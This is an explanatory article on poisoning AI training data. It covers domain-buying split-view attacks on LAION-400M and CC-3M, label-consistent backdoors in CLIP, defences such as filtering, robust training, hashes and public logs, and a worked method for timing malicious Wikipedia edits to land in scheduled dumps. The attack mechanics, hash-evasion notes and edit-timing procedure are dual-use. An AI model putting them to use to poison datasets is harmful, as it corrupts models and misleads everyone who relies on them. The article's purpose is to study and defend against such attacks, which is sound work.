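Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, an undated article that summarises a piece from the technology site MakeUseOf, describes three tools of this kind. Nepenthes leads crawlers into an endless series of links to meaningless text. Iocaine sits between a website and its visitors and gives poisoned links to any crawler it recognises. AI Labyrinth, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, sends crawlers through pages of AI-generated text, and large publishers, including the Associated Press and Condé Nast, have begun to use it.

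These tools mainly protect websites by wasting a crawler's time and computing power. Some of the meaningless text may reach a training set, but Rambler concludes that nobody can demonstrate a broad effect on models. Most large AI companies say little about the subject. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers run into poisoning attempts, but this doesn't show that any of the text got through its filters.

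An attacker could make a split-view attack harder to find by serving different content to different visitors. Because img2dataset sent a fixed user agent, the new owner of a lapsed domain could have returned a malicious image only to requests with that user agent, and a harmless one to everyone else, including a researcher checking the site in an ordinary browser. The searches of CC-3M and LAION-400M could have exposed such an attack only if the researchers' download requests looked like those of the intended victims.

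## Changing an image model through bought web addresses

The buyer of a lapsed domain controls the image but not its caption, so training on a malicious image may not have the effect the attacker wants. To test whether changing images alone is enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some of the images.

### How an unchanged caption can mislead a model

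CLIP has two neural networks. An image encoder f turns a picture x into an embedding f(x), and a text encoder g turns a caption c into an embedding g(c) of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's embedding is close to its own caption's embedding and far from those of other captions.

The trained model can then sort pictures into classes it was never specifically trained to recognise, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a description d_j for each class j, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the class whose description is closest to the picture:

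predicted class of x = the j with the largest cosine similarity between f(x) and g(d_j)

This procedure does not check whether captions are true. If one photograph of a dog appears under 1,000 captions that mention apples, training moves its embedding towards that of the word "apple", and the model may then classify that photograph as an apple. A domain buyer can cause this by serving the dog photograph at addresses whose existing captions mention apples.

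The attack comes from an earlier paper whose attacker had more freedom. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, let the attacker add complete pairs of images and captions to a dataset. For a chosen picture x' and a target word y', the attacker adds

P = {(x', c) : c is a caption related to y'}

One of their two ways of finding captions was to search the training set for the target word, so their attacker could write captions but didn't need to. A domain buyer does almost the same thing, but replaces an existing pair (x_i, c_i) with (x', c_i) and can use only captions whose images were on domains they have bought.

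Varied captions help the attacker. Training can bring a picture and its caption together by moving either embedding, and the attack works only if the picture's embedding moves. Carlini and Terzis explain that moving one picture's embedding is simpler than moving the embeddings of many different captions. A domain buyer gets this variety automatically, because different websites describe apples in different words.

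Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to estimate their attack's success rate, and found that with three malicious pairs among the 3 million in CC-3M, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label 40% of the time. With 15 malicious pairs among 15 million images from YFCC, another collection of captioned web images, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. LAION-400M is more than 100 times the size of CC-3M, so these results did not show whether a domain buyer could do the same there.

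### The test on LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues replaced images only in their own copy of the dataset, so nobody else received a malicious image. They had two goals.

The first was to make the model misclassify particular pictures. The researchers chose ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each class name had to appear in at least 1,000 captions of images on cheap lapsed domains. For each class, they substituted one unrelated picture for 1,000 images whose captions contained the class name.

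The other goal was to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures. The filter, which comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, uses CLIP embeddings to measure how close a picture is to a list of "not safe for work" concepts and flags any that is too close. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images marked as unsafe in LAION-400M's index.

For each goal, Carlini and colleagues capped the total cost of the domains hosting the replaced images at $1,000. Retraining CLIP is expensive, so they tested all twenty pictures in a single model. They used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, with the ViT-B-32 image encoder, and trained it for 32 epochs, or passes through the dataset, on 16 A100 processors.

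The model gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's label. The safety filter flagged nine of the ten harmless pictures. The paper's main text gives the filter's rate as "above 90%", which would mean all ten pictures, so the appendix's figure of 90% is safer to use.

The appendix mistakenly gives the poisoning rate for each picture as 0.000025% of the training examples. The correct figure, given in the main text, is 0.00025%, or 1,000 out of about 408 million. Attacking all ten pictures for one goal meant replacing 10,000 images, or 0.0025% of the dataset. An attacker with $1,000 could buy control of about twenty times as many images in LAION-400M if the captions didn't matter.

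The poisoning rate for each picture is only 2.5 times the 0.0001% that Carlini and Terzis used on CC-3M, but the number of copies is far larger. Over 32 epochs, the model was trained on each chosen picture about 32,000 times, compared with about 90 times for the CC-3M models, which used three copies and 30 epochs.

It isn't clear whether the share or the number of malicious images matters more. In backdoor tests by Carlini and Terzis, 300 malicious images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million, while 75 became less effective once the dataset passed a million. This suggests that an attacker needs a minimum number of images, which rises slowly with the size of the dataset. But LAION-400M is far larger than the datasets in those tests, and Carlini and colleagues report results for only one number of malicious images, 1,000.

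### How much one model can show

Fifteen successes out of twenty are good evidence that an attacker can poison a model of this kind without controlling the captions. The success rates are much less certain. If the pictures were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would be 26% to 88% for six successes out of ten, and 55% to almost 100% for nine out of ten. These intervals are probably too narrow because all twenty pictures shared one training run.

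The gap between 60% and 90% could therefore be chance. A real difference is also plausible, because a picture need only be close to one forbidden concept to trigger the filter, but must be closer to the target class than to any of the other 999 to be misclassified as intended.

The filter result also applies only to filters that use the poisoned model. Copies of Stable Diffusion's filter already in use rely on a CLIP model trained earlier, so a later change to LAION-400M's images would not affect them.

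No one appears to have published a replication at this scale. The computing required is a likely reason. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train each model on CC-3M and about 600 on YFCC, and YFCC is less than a twentieth the size of LAION-400M.

Smaller experiments support the claim that controlling the images is enough, though for a different attack. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which presents a way to repair poisoned models, includes tests of a label-consistent backdoor, in which the attacker adds a trigger to an image and leaves its caption alone. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes the version a domain buyer could use, in which the caption already names the target. The buyer would serve pictures of bananas with a small mark in the corner at addresses whose captions mention bananas, so that the model learns to connect the mark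 with bananas. The model might then identify any picture with the mark as a banana.

Two recent studies found that this works well against undefended models. It succeeded 71% of the time in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and about 84% of the time in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Both studies poisoned 0.5% of the training pairs, 2,000 times the share each picture replaced in the OpenCLIP experiment. In the full CC-3M dataset, 0.5% is about 16,500 images, but $1,000 buys roughly 2,600, and only some of those would have a suitable caption.

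### Filtering out mismatched pairs

A client can try to remove malicious pairs before training. The simplest filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each picture matches its caption and discards the pairs with the lowest scores. It should work well against the OpenCLIP attack, because a picture of a dog with a caption about apples is an obvious mismatch.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested this filter against 19 attack set-ups. Against targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the model to mislabel one chosen picture, it removed every malicious pair, along with 4.8% of the clean ones. Their own, much more elaborate filter did no better on that attack. LAION-400M's makers had already used CLIP to filter their dataset, but they ran it on the original pictures, so a client would have to run the filter again after downloading.

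The label-consistent backdoor is harder to filter out because the picture matches its caption. Chen and colleagues measured how well filters detect attacks using AUROC, the probability that a filter rates a random malicious image-caption pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The simple CLIP filter scored above 0.99 on seven of the nine attacks they tried, but only 0.79 on the label-consistent one.

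Chen and colleagues propose a two-stage filter called CASCADE. It first looks for pairs whose picture and caption disagree, then for other pairs whose captions resemble those of the most suspicious ones. The second stage relies on the fact that attackers in this field usually write their captions from templates. A domain buyer cannot write the captions, so caption similarity would probably be a weaker clue in a split-view attack.

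CASCADE still scored 0.945 on the label-consistent backdoor, compared with 0.9999 on seven of the other attacks. To catch every malicious pair, it had to discard 11.5% of the clean ones, but training on the remaining pairs reduced the attack's success rate from about 84% to under 1%.

Low poisoning rates may be a bigger obstacle. When Li and colleagues varied the rate for one backdoor attack, TraceGuard missed the malicious pairs at all four rates they tried below 5%. In the OpenCLIP experiment, each picture replaced 0.00025% of the dataset, a share 20,000 times smaller than 5%. The largest collections in Li and colleagues' timing tests had about 600,000 examples, so it is unclear how well the method would scale to hundreds of millions.

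Filtering out most of the malicious examples may not be enough either. In a test of *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the TraceGuard filter removed 91% of them, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as with no filter. A domain buyer couldn't use this particular attack, because it poisons captions.

### Training that ignores the planted caption

Other defences keep the malicious pictures but try to stop the model from linking them to their captions. RoCLIP, introduced in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), matches each picture during training with the most similar caption from a random pool. A photograph of a dog with a caption about apples should then get a caption about a dog. SafeCLIP, from *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), sorts picture-caption pairs into safe and risky, and uses only the safe pairs to train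 the model to match pictures with captions.

Zhang and colleagues developed OTCCLIP, which also finds a new caption for each picture. It compares parts of the picture with individual words, while RoCLIP compares the picture and caption as wholes. They tested all three methods on a million pairs from CC-3M and measured how often each attack succeeded:

| Training method | Targeted poisoning | Label-consistent backdoor |
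|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.75% | 71.0% |
| RoCLIP | 56.25% | 5.31% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.25% | 0% |
| OTCCLIP | 0% | 0% |

All the success rates for targeted poisoning are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues used sixteen pictures. If so, the results for SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP differ by only one picture.

The label-consistent column reports a direct test against an attacker who controls only images, and the targeted column reports a close approximation. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker supply the captions, but the attacker may take them from existing captions that contain the target word, as in *Better Safe than Sorry*. The resulting pairs look just like those a domain buyer could create.

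The main difference from the LAION-400M attack is again scale. Zhang and colleagues give a targeted poisoning rate of 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another, and even the lower figure is 200 times the rate per picture in the OpenCLIP experiment. A lower rate might not weaken RoCLIP or OTCCLIP much, since both find a new caption for each picture separately, but nobody seems to have tested this on hundreds of millions of pairs.

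These methods also have drawbacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, SafeCLIP classifies more than 70% of the clean data as risky when 0.5% of the dataset is malicious. OTCCLIP needs extra computation for its matching, which they acknowledge could be a problem with very large datasets.

Researchers who test such defences also face the split-view problem, because they need a clean dataset to start from. The *CleanCLIP* team used a copy of CC-3M they had downloaded in January 2022. They knew that poisoning such a dataset was practical, but assumed that their copy was clean.

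## Content hashes as a defence against split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues recommend that clients reject every file that differs from the one the maintainer collected. This stops malicious images at the download, whereas clients who filter picture-caption pairs or change the training method have already downloaded them.

The check uses a cryptographic hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. The recommended function, SHA-256, produces 256-bit hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing file.

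The defence has three steps:

1. The maintainer downloads image x_i, computes h_i = H(x_i) and adds the result to the list, so that each line contains (url_i, c_i, h_i).
2. The client's downloader later fetches whatever url_i returns, which may be a different file x_i', and computes H(x_i').
3. If H(x_i') = h_i, the downloader keeps the image. Otherwise it discards the image and its caption.

In the example of the lapsed photography site, the buyer's picture would fail this check in January 2022. The client would end up with one fewer image, just as it would have if nobody had bought the domain.

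Hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B total about 186 gigabytes. A copy of the images takes up 240 terabytes, well over 1,000 times as much, according to the *img2dataset* downloader's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the client has exactly the file the maintainer hashed. The check therefore catches any later change, however the attacker made it. It works against someone who breaks into a website or tampers with unencrypted traffic, even though those attackers are outside the threat model.

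A match doesn't prove that the file was harmless to begin with. If an attacker already controlled the page when the maintainer visited, the list will contain a valid hash of a malicious image. The same can happen if the maintainer collects an image at time t_i but hashes a fresh download at some later time s_i. An attacker who changes the image between those two times passes the check:

t_i < t̂_i < s_i

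Hashes for LAION-400M could certify poisoned images, because nobody kept the original files and any hashes must come from a later download. If a domain buyer had already replaced an image by then, its hash would match the replacement. The search for past attacks could have missed such a case. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper about an attack that degrades image classifiers by subtly altering their training images, recommends hashing only after the defenders have secured a copy they know to be clean.

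It also matters where the client gets the hash. *Secure installs*, a page in the documentation for pip, the standard Python package installer, warns that a hash supplied by the same remote server as the package protects against corrupted downloads but not against tampering. Anyone who could replace the package there could replace its hash too. Image lists are safer in this respect because the image comes from a stranger's website and the hash comes from the list's maintainer.

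Someone who can alter the list can change the address, caption and hash together. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) proposes digitally signing each pair of data and label. Anyone can compute a hash, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so checking the signature would expose a change to either the image or the caption. Signatures still don't protect against an image that was malicious before signing or a dishonest key holder.

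Carlini and colleagues accept these limits because their threat model assumes that maintainers and downloader developers are honest. Clients already rely on both, so the researchers saw hashing as the quickest improvement available.

### The cost on CC-3M

Hash checking works well if harmless images stay the same, but websites often resize, crop or recompress them, or replace them with sharper versions, and each change produces a new hash.

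Carlini and colleagues measured the effect by comparing a 2018 copy of CC-3M with a 2023 download from the same addresses. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the original hash. A client that checked hashes would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, and kept a third of the original dataset.

Nearly all of the discarded images were probably harmless. The researchers' search for past attacks on CC-3M found only advertisements from a domain squatter, and the check discards roughly 700 images for every one that an attacker with $1,000 could have poisoned.

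A client could try to keep some of them by discarding a changed image only if its domain has also changed owners. This test would have the same gaps as the researchers' search for past attacks.

The CC-3M comparison covers five years, so a client who downloads a new dataset promptly should lose less, though how much less is unclear. In LAION-400M, most of the changes that the researchers found by comparing CLIP embeddings had appeared within five months of the release. Either many images changed early, or some of the difference came from how the two sets of embeddings were computed.

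Carlini and colleagues counted lost images but did not measure how much worse a model becomes without them. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark that fixes the training procedure and compares datasets, gives some idea. In its experiments, CLIP models received the same amount of training on random subsets of the CommonPool list, and larger subsets always gave better models.

Careful selection, by contrast, improved accuracy. At the largest scale, a model trained on 1.4 billion images chosen for quality classified 79.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 72.3% for one trained on all 12.8 billion. Removing images can therefore help, but only if they are the right ones. A hash check removes images whose files have changed, which has little to do with quality, so the random subsets are the closer comparison.

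### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash, which is designed to survive small visual changes, would save most of the images that an exact check discards. The maintainer publishes p_i = P(x_i), where P is the perceptual hash function, and the downloader accepts a new file if its hash is close enough:

d(P(x_i'), p_i) ≤ τ

d is the number of bits in which the two hashes differ, and τ is the maximum number the client accepts. A recompressed picture of the bus station should pass, and an ordinary photograph of a dog should fail. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes of this kind.

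The attacker has to find a picture that looks like the dog but has a hash close to that of the bus station. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes the same problem in systems that scan people's devices for known illegal images, where an attacker slightly distorts a picture until it has a hash chosen in advance. The hash function has to be public because every device runs it, and the same would be true for a dataset that clients check themselves.

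Perceptual hashes based on neural networks, such as NeuralHash, are especially easy to fool because an attacker can calculate which distortions move the hash toward the value they want. PDQ, which doesn't use a neural network, includes rounding steps that prevent this calculation. Attackers can still estimate which distortions work by trying many small changes, or attack the function's components separately.

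Carlini and colleagues conclude from earlier work of this kind that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. They did not test this on a dataset, and they list near-duplicate checks among the questions for future research. Their conclusion may be too strong for the unskilled attacker in their threat model. In the LAION-400M experiment, they put the same picture at 1,000 addresses. It would have failed nearly every perceptual check, because each address had a different original. To pass the checks, the attacker would have to make 1,000 versions, each adjusted to match a different hash. Software can automate this, but it is still harder than buying a domain and uploading a file.

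The label-consistent backdoor could more easily pass a perceptual check. An attacker who still has the original picture of a banana could add a small mark in the corner and serve the altered picture at the same address. Because a perceptual hash tolerates small changes, the altered picture might well pass with no further work by the attacker.

### Adoption by datasets and downloaders

Hashes had little effect on the first datasets that included them. FaceScrub and PubFig were the only two of the ten original datasets with cryptographic hashes of their images, and PubFig gained them only in version 1.2. Neither had an official downloader, so clients used third-party scripts. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate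 program.

LAION-5B also had a version with hashes, but they covered only the text of each URL and caption, so a hash stays the same even if the image at the URL changes.

After the researchers told them about the attack, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes of the image files: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset for checking hashes, and put backup hashes in public storage for datasets where they had the original files or close to the originals. A client can use the backup hashes without waiting for a maintainer, but then has to trust the researchers who made them.

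Only some later datasets provided cryptographic hashes. Falcon RefinedWeb, MMC4 and OBELICS all appeared after the first version of the paper, and none included them. MMC4 and OBELICS combine images with text from the surrounding web pages. CommonPool has a SHA-256 hash for every image, a decision that *DataComp* credits to Carlini and colleagues. These hashes protect later downloads of a list several times larger than any in the survey. CommonPool's makers had downloaded the images themselves, so the hashes presumably describe what they saw when they built the dataset.

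#### Checking is still optional

According to PyPI, the current version of img2dataset, as of October 2026, computes a SHA-256 hash of each file by default and saves it with the image's metadata, but does not check hashes unless the user turns on a separate setting. The documentation recommends turning it on "if you want to be extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are still good.

The program normally resizes and recompresses each image, so the stored picture no longer matches the original hash. But a client who kept the hashes that the program saves by default can compare them with the published ones without downloading anything again, provided that both use the same hash function.

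The hashes added to LAION-5B may not be the type that img2dataset computes by default. Carlini and colleagues describe them as SHA-256, but LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes the dataset, says it computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, two older types. The img2dataset documentation supports LAION's account, since its example of a hash check uses MD5. If LAION is right, a client that runs img2dataset with default settings gets SHA-256 hashes and has no matching column to compare them with.

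MD5 is also weaker than SHA-256. The practical attacks on MD5 let someone create two files with the same hash, but they don't let anyone match someone else's existing file. An attacker who planned ahead could publish the harmless file of such a pair before the maintainer's visit and swap in the malicious one afterwards, but someone who buys the domain after the list comes out can't do this. *Trainwreck* therefore overstates the danger from a domain buyer when it warns that an attacker may be able to pad a malicious file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. SHA-256 removes the problem, so there is little reason to choose MD5 for a new list.

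Croissant, a widely used metadata format for machine-learning datasets, also has a field for the SHA-256 hash of each file. In a distributed dataset, that file is normally the address list. Its hash would reveal a change to the list but not to an image, unless the maintainer also included a hash for each image in the list.

#### Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs.

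LAION computed its image hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning research, and they later helped it clean the dataset. It compared them with more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and a smaller set from the Stanford researcher. It then removed 2,236 links, and none of its staff had to open a suspected image. Maintainers therefore have a reason to publish hashes even if they think poisoning is unlikely.

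LAION also says the hashes ensure that no previously unknown image can enter a training set built from the list, but this is true only for clients who turn on the check. In June 2026, the Hugging Face download page for the cleaned English-language part required visitors to share their contact details but had no dataset card, the page where publishers usually explain how to use a dataset. The download page listed 4,269 downloads for the previous month. That figure covers only downloads from the page, so it doesn't show how many people then fetched the images or how many of them checked the hashes.

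### The reviewers' objection

The programme committee of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper and valued its measurements, but also published a pointed criticism. The committee said that an attack paper should either defeat an existing defence or reveal a weakness that researchers had overlooked, and that this one did neither, because the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing.

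Carlini and colleagues agreed with the last point and replied that it describes "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". They compared their attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers have long had a complete defence against SQL injection, but it remains a concern because many don't use that defence. They added that dataset makers have a good reason not to require hash checks, since checking shrinks CC-3M by a factor of three. According to the reply, LAION-400M's makers had made their hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

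The claim about every large dataset is too broad. YFCC100M, from 2016, distributes the files themselves, and CommonPool, from 2023, includes SHA-256 hashes. But CommonPool's makers added the hashes because of the paper, which suggests that the weakness had been overlooked.

The objection also applies only to the paper's split-view attack. A hash would not protect against frontrunning, because the curator would compute it from a snapshot that already contains the malicious edit.

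Checking content hashes, a defence against split-view poisoning, is standard mainly for software. A published version of a program should never change, so a mismatch is a good reason to reject it. Images on the web often change for innocent reasons, so most of the data the same check rejects is good. The comparison with SQL injection has a similar flaw, because the usual defence there separates a visitor's input from the database commands without throwing away most of the legitimate input.

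The argument about lost data is therefore the strongest part of the reply. It explains why informed maintainers and clients might leave the protection off, which neglect would not explain. It also conflicts somewhat with the paper's abstract, which calls the recommended defences "low-overhead". That description is fair for the computing and storage they need, but not for the data a client loses.

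### Distributing the files themselves

A maintainer could avoid the trade-off by distributing the images instead of their addresses. Clients would receive the same files the maintainer collected, so later changes to a website would neither poison nor shrink the dataset. All 1.8 million changed images in CC-3M would still be available in their 2018 form.

Carlini and colleagues call distributing full copies of the data the simplest defence, but consider it unrealistic for most web-scale datasets, for the same reasons that maintainers publish address lists instead. The security company Trail of Bits, introducing its own tool in *Datasig* (2025), likewise says that keeping full copies of training data is often impractical or legally problematic.

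LAION's experience shows how serious the legal risk of distributing images can be. LAION says it has only ever distributed links and metadata. If it had distributed the files, it would have supplied any illegal images itself, and deleting links would not have removed them from copies people already had. Human Rights Watch also reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. If a dataset contains only links, a family can keep a photograph out of future downloads by taking it down, whereas a redistributed file stays in the dataset until the maintainer removes it.

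Distributing files would also turn the dataset into a snapshot, with the same weakness as other snapshots. If the maintainer collected a malicious image, everyone would get it, including clients who might otherwise have found a dead link or a restored picture.

### Public logs

Neither hashes nor shared files protect a client from a maintainer who sends different versions to different people. An intruder who took over the maintainer's server could send one company a list with altered captions and matching hashes, which the company's downloader would accept without reporting a problem, and send everyone else the normal list.

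Carlini and colleagues suggest a public record modelled on certificate transparency's logs of website certificates. They only sketch the idea, but a simple version could work as follows:

1. The maintainer computes a single hash L of the whole list, including every address, caption and image hash.
2. The maintainer enters L, with a version number, in a public log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.
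3. Each client hashes the list they received and looks for the result in the log.

If an intruder gives one client a different list from everyone else's without adding its hash to the log, the client's check fails. If the intruder does add the hash, anyone watching the log can see a second list under the same version number and question it.

A dishonest log operator could still hide the extra entry by creating a split view, as in certificate transparency. The usual remedy is for independent observers to compare what the operator has shown them.

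The researchers propose similar records for the other parties that clients trust. Curators could log their snapshots so that everyone can confirm they have the same copy. Developers could log each released version of a downloader, which would make it harder to give selected users a malicious version. Public records could also help people find wrong captions and expired addresses, especially if several maintainers keep updating a list.

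The earlier *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes putting a description of the data used, called a manifest, on a public distributed ledger so that anyone can confirm that attackers haven't altered the data. The aim was to avoid relying on statistical detection of malicious examples, which raises false alarms and misses some of them.

A log or ledger shows whether everyone received the same list, but not whether the list is good. If a maintainer unknowingly gives every client the same malicious image with a valid hash, all the entries will agree. Investigators could still use the record afterwards to establish which versions contained the image.

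Clients may also want to compare the images they actually downloaded, since dead links and changed files make each copy slightly different. Trail of Bits built a prototype for comparing datasets without sharing their contents. Datasig hashes every item and condenses the results into a fingerprint of 400 values. The share of values that match in two fingerprints estimates the datasets' Jaccard index, the number of items they have in common divided by the number of distinct items in both:

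J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the tool estimated that the full training set and half of it were 52.5% similar. The correct answer was 50%, so the estimate was within the expected error of about 5%.

That precision is enough to tell which dataset a developer used, but not to detect a split-view attack. If two copies of LAION-400M differed only in the 1,000 images needed to target one picture, their Jaccard index would be about 0.999995. The chance that any of the 400 values differed would be about 0.2%, so the fingerprints would almost certainly be identical. Finding the 1,000 images would require comparing the hashes one by one.

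## Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Hashes and public logs don't stop frontrunning, where the attacker edits an article shortly before the curator copies it. Knowing the snapshot's date isn't enough to time the edit, because in 2022 the copying software took nearly a day to work through English Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues studied how closely an outsider could predict when the software would reach a particular article, and how often an edit made just before then would still be there when the article was copied.

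### Why training sets use copies of Wikipedia

Collecting all of Wikipedia's live pages one by one is slow, and Wikipedia discourages it. On its database download page, Wikipedia asks people not to use a web crawler to download large numbers of articles, because aggressive crawling can slow the site dramatically. The page includes a sample email to the operator of a blocked crawler that had been fetching up to 50 pages a second. According to the email, crawlers should wait at least a second between requests, and crawling the whole site at that speed would take several weeks.

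Wikipedia offers its dumps as the alternative. In 2024, the current text of every English article fit in a single compressed file of just over 19 gigabytes. A dump contains the wikitext that editors type, so Wikipedia's servers don't have to convert it into web pages.

Tools for preparing training data are designed to use these files. Curator, a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, finds the dump for a chosen language and date, downloads it, removes the markup and saves the articles as plain text.

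Wikipedia asks people, on its download page, not to crawl the live site. The page is a how-to guide, not a formal policy, so Carlini and colleagues slightly overstate the rule when they write that Wikipedia forbids crawling, although it does block crawlers that cause trouble. Many operators ignore the request. An article in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, explains that crawlers "bulk read" large numbers of live pages, including pages that few people visit.

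An attacker can time an edit to the dumps because Wikimedia, the non-profit foundation that runs Wikipedia, makes them on a schedule. Developers who train on live pages can also pick up a malicious edit, but the attacker has no timetable for their crawls.

### How a removed edit survives

Wikipedia stores every version of an article as a separate revision. When a moderator undoes vandalism, the vandal's revision stays in the article's history, and readers see the moderator's correction because it is the newest revision.

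The most commonly used Wikipedia dump contains only the newest revision of each article at the time of copying. If that revision is a vandal's, the dump keeps the false text even if a moderator reverts it 20 minutes later. Wikimedia's dumps of every revision also stop at the time of copying, so they lack the correction.

The next dump will normally contain the corrected article. A client who compared the two dumps could notice that the false text was gone, but the correction does not help a client who has already trained a model on the first dump.

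False text can also spread to other datasets. Carlini and colleagues give the example of DBpedia, a large database of facts that software extracts from Wikipedia's snapshots. People use it to answer questions such as "which politicians were gang members?", and one well-timed edit to an innocent politician's article could add that politician to the results. Such databases may be updated less often than Wikipedia's snapshots, so the false entry could remain for months.

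Some datasets for training question-answering models depend on such databases. LC-QuAD, for instance, pairs each question with a database query, so a false entry in the database changes the answer. Datasets that store the answers directly avoid this problem, unless their makers took the answers from a poisoned snapshot.

### The snapshot process in 2022

In 2022, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software sorted the articles by numerical ID, divided them into consecutive chunks and assigned each chunk to a worker, one of several copies of the program running at the same time. Each worker went through its chunk in order.

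According to Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ*, there were 27 chunks. The computer had 32 processor cores, but some jobs failed when all 32 ran at once, and 27 left some capacity for other tasks.

Outsiders could also see how each dump was divided, because each file's name includes the first and last page IDs it contains. corpus-wrangler's *Downloading Wikipedia*, a guide to a software library for processing these files, cites an October 2020 file whose name shows that it holds IDs 1 to 41,242.

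An article's copy time depends on its position in its chunk. The last article in one chunk and the first in the next have neighbouring IDs, but the software may copy them almost a day apart. An edit made at noon could therefore be too late for one article and hours early for another.

Carlini and colleagues show this by plotting the time of edits around the 1 June 2022 snapshot against article ID. The boundary between edits that got into the snapshot and those that missed it is a sawtooth. It rises steadily as a worker moves through its chunk, then drops back to the start time at the beginning of the next chunk.

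According to Wikimedia, the software first wrote "stubs", which list each page's revisions without their text, and then used the stubs to fetch the text. An edit made after the software had listed a page's revisions was presumably too late, even if the software had not yet fetched the text. An attacker doesn't need to know which step sets the deadline, because the prediction method estimates it from the edits that the snapshots included.

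All of this describes the process in 2022. Wikimedia now labels these dumps deprecated and directs users to a newer type of export.

### Predicting when the software will reach an article

Let t_0 be the time when the current snapshot starts, and t_i the time when the software copies article i. The times for the previous snapshot are t_0,prev and t_i,prev.

Wikimedia publishes live statistics on its snapshots, so anyone can look up both start times. The workers also move at nearly the same speed every time. The delay between the start of the snapshot and the copying of article i should therefore be about the same as before:

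t_i − t_0 ≈ t_i,prev − t_0,prev

Adding t_0 to both sides gives the prediction:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

The attacker still has to find t_i,prev, because the snapshot does not record when the software copied each article. But Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit, and the software must have copied the article after the last edit that the previous snapshot includes and before the first one that it lacks.

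These two edits bound t_i,prev, but the interval between them is usually too wide to be useful because several days often pass between edits to the same article.

Other articles in the same chunk can narrow the bracket, because the worker copies them in order. If the snapshot includes an edit made to an earlier article at 06:10, the worker was still at or before that article at 06:10, so it must have reached article i later. If the snapshot lacks an edit made to a later article at 07:10, the worker had already passed that article by then, and must have copied article i before 07:10. The narrowest bracket is therefore:

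- **low_i:** the time of the latest included edit to article i or any earlier article in its chunk.
- **high_i:** the time of the earliest missing edit to article i or any later article in its chunk.

Finally, Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through the brackets of all the articles in a chunk. A worker that moves at a steady speed should follow the line closely, and its height at article i gives a single estimate of t_i,prev.

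#### An example with invented times

Suppose an attacker wants to edit article 300, and the previous snapshot started at 00:00 on 1 June. Five articles in the same chunk have these edits around that date, and the articles between them have none:

| Article ID | Last edit included | First edit missing | Narrowed bracket on 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 June, 05:40 | 1 June, 09:10 | 05:40 to 07:10 |
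| 200 | 1 June, 06:10 | 3 June, 11:00 | 06:10 to 07:10 |
| 300 | 29 May, 14:00 | 4 June, 08:00 | 06:10 to 07:10 |
| 400 | 31 May, 20:00 | 1 June, 07:10 | 06:10 to 07:10 |
| 500 | 1 June, 07:05 | 1 June, 08:00 | 07:05 to 08:00 |

Article 300's own edits narrow the time of its snapshot to a window of nearly six days. The edit to article 200 that the snapshot included and the edit to article 400 that it missed narrow that window to one hour.

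A straight line through the midpoints of the five brackets puts article 300 at about 6 hours and 48 minutes after the start. If the next snapshot starts at 00:15 on 20 June, the attacker predicts that the software will reach article 300 at 07:03.

Suppose the workers run slightly faster and the software copies the article at 06:45. An edit at the predicted time, 07:03, would be 18 minutes too late. An attacker who edited 40 minutes before the predicted time, at 06:23, would succeed if the edit lasted at least 22 minutes.

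#### How accurate the predictions were

Nobody outside Wikimedia knew the true copy times, so Carlini and colleagues could not measure the error directly and instead measured two parts of it separately.

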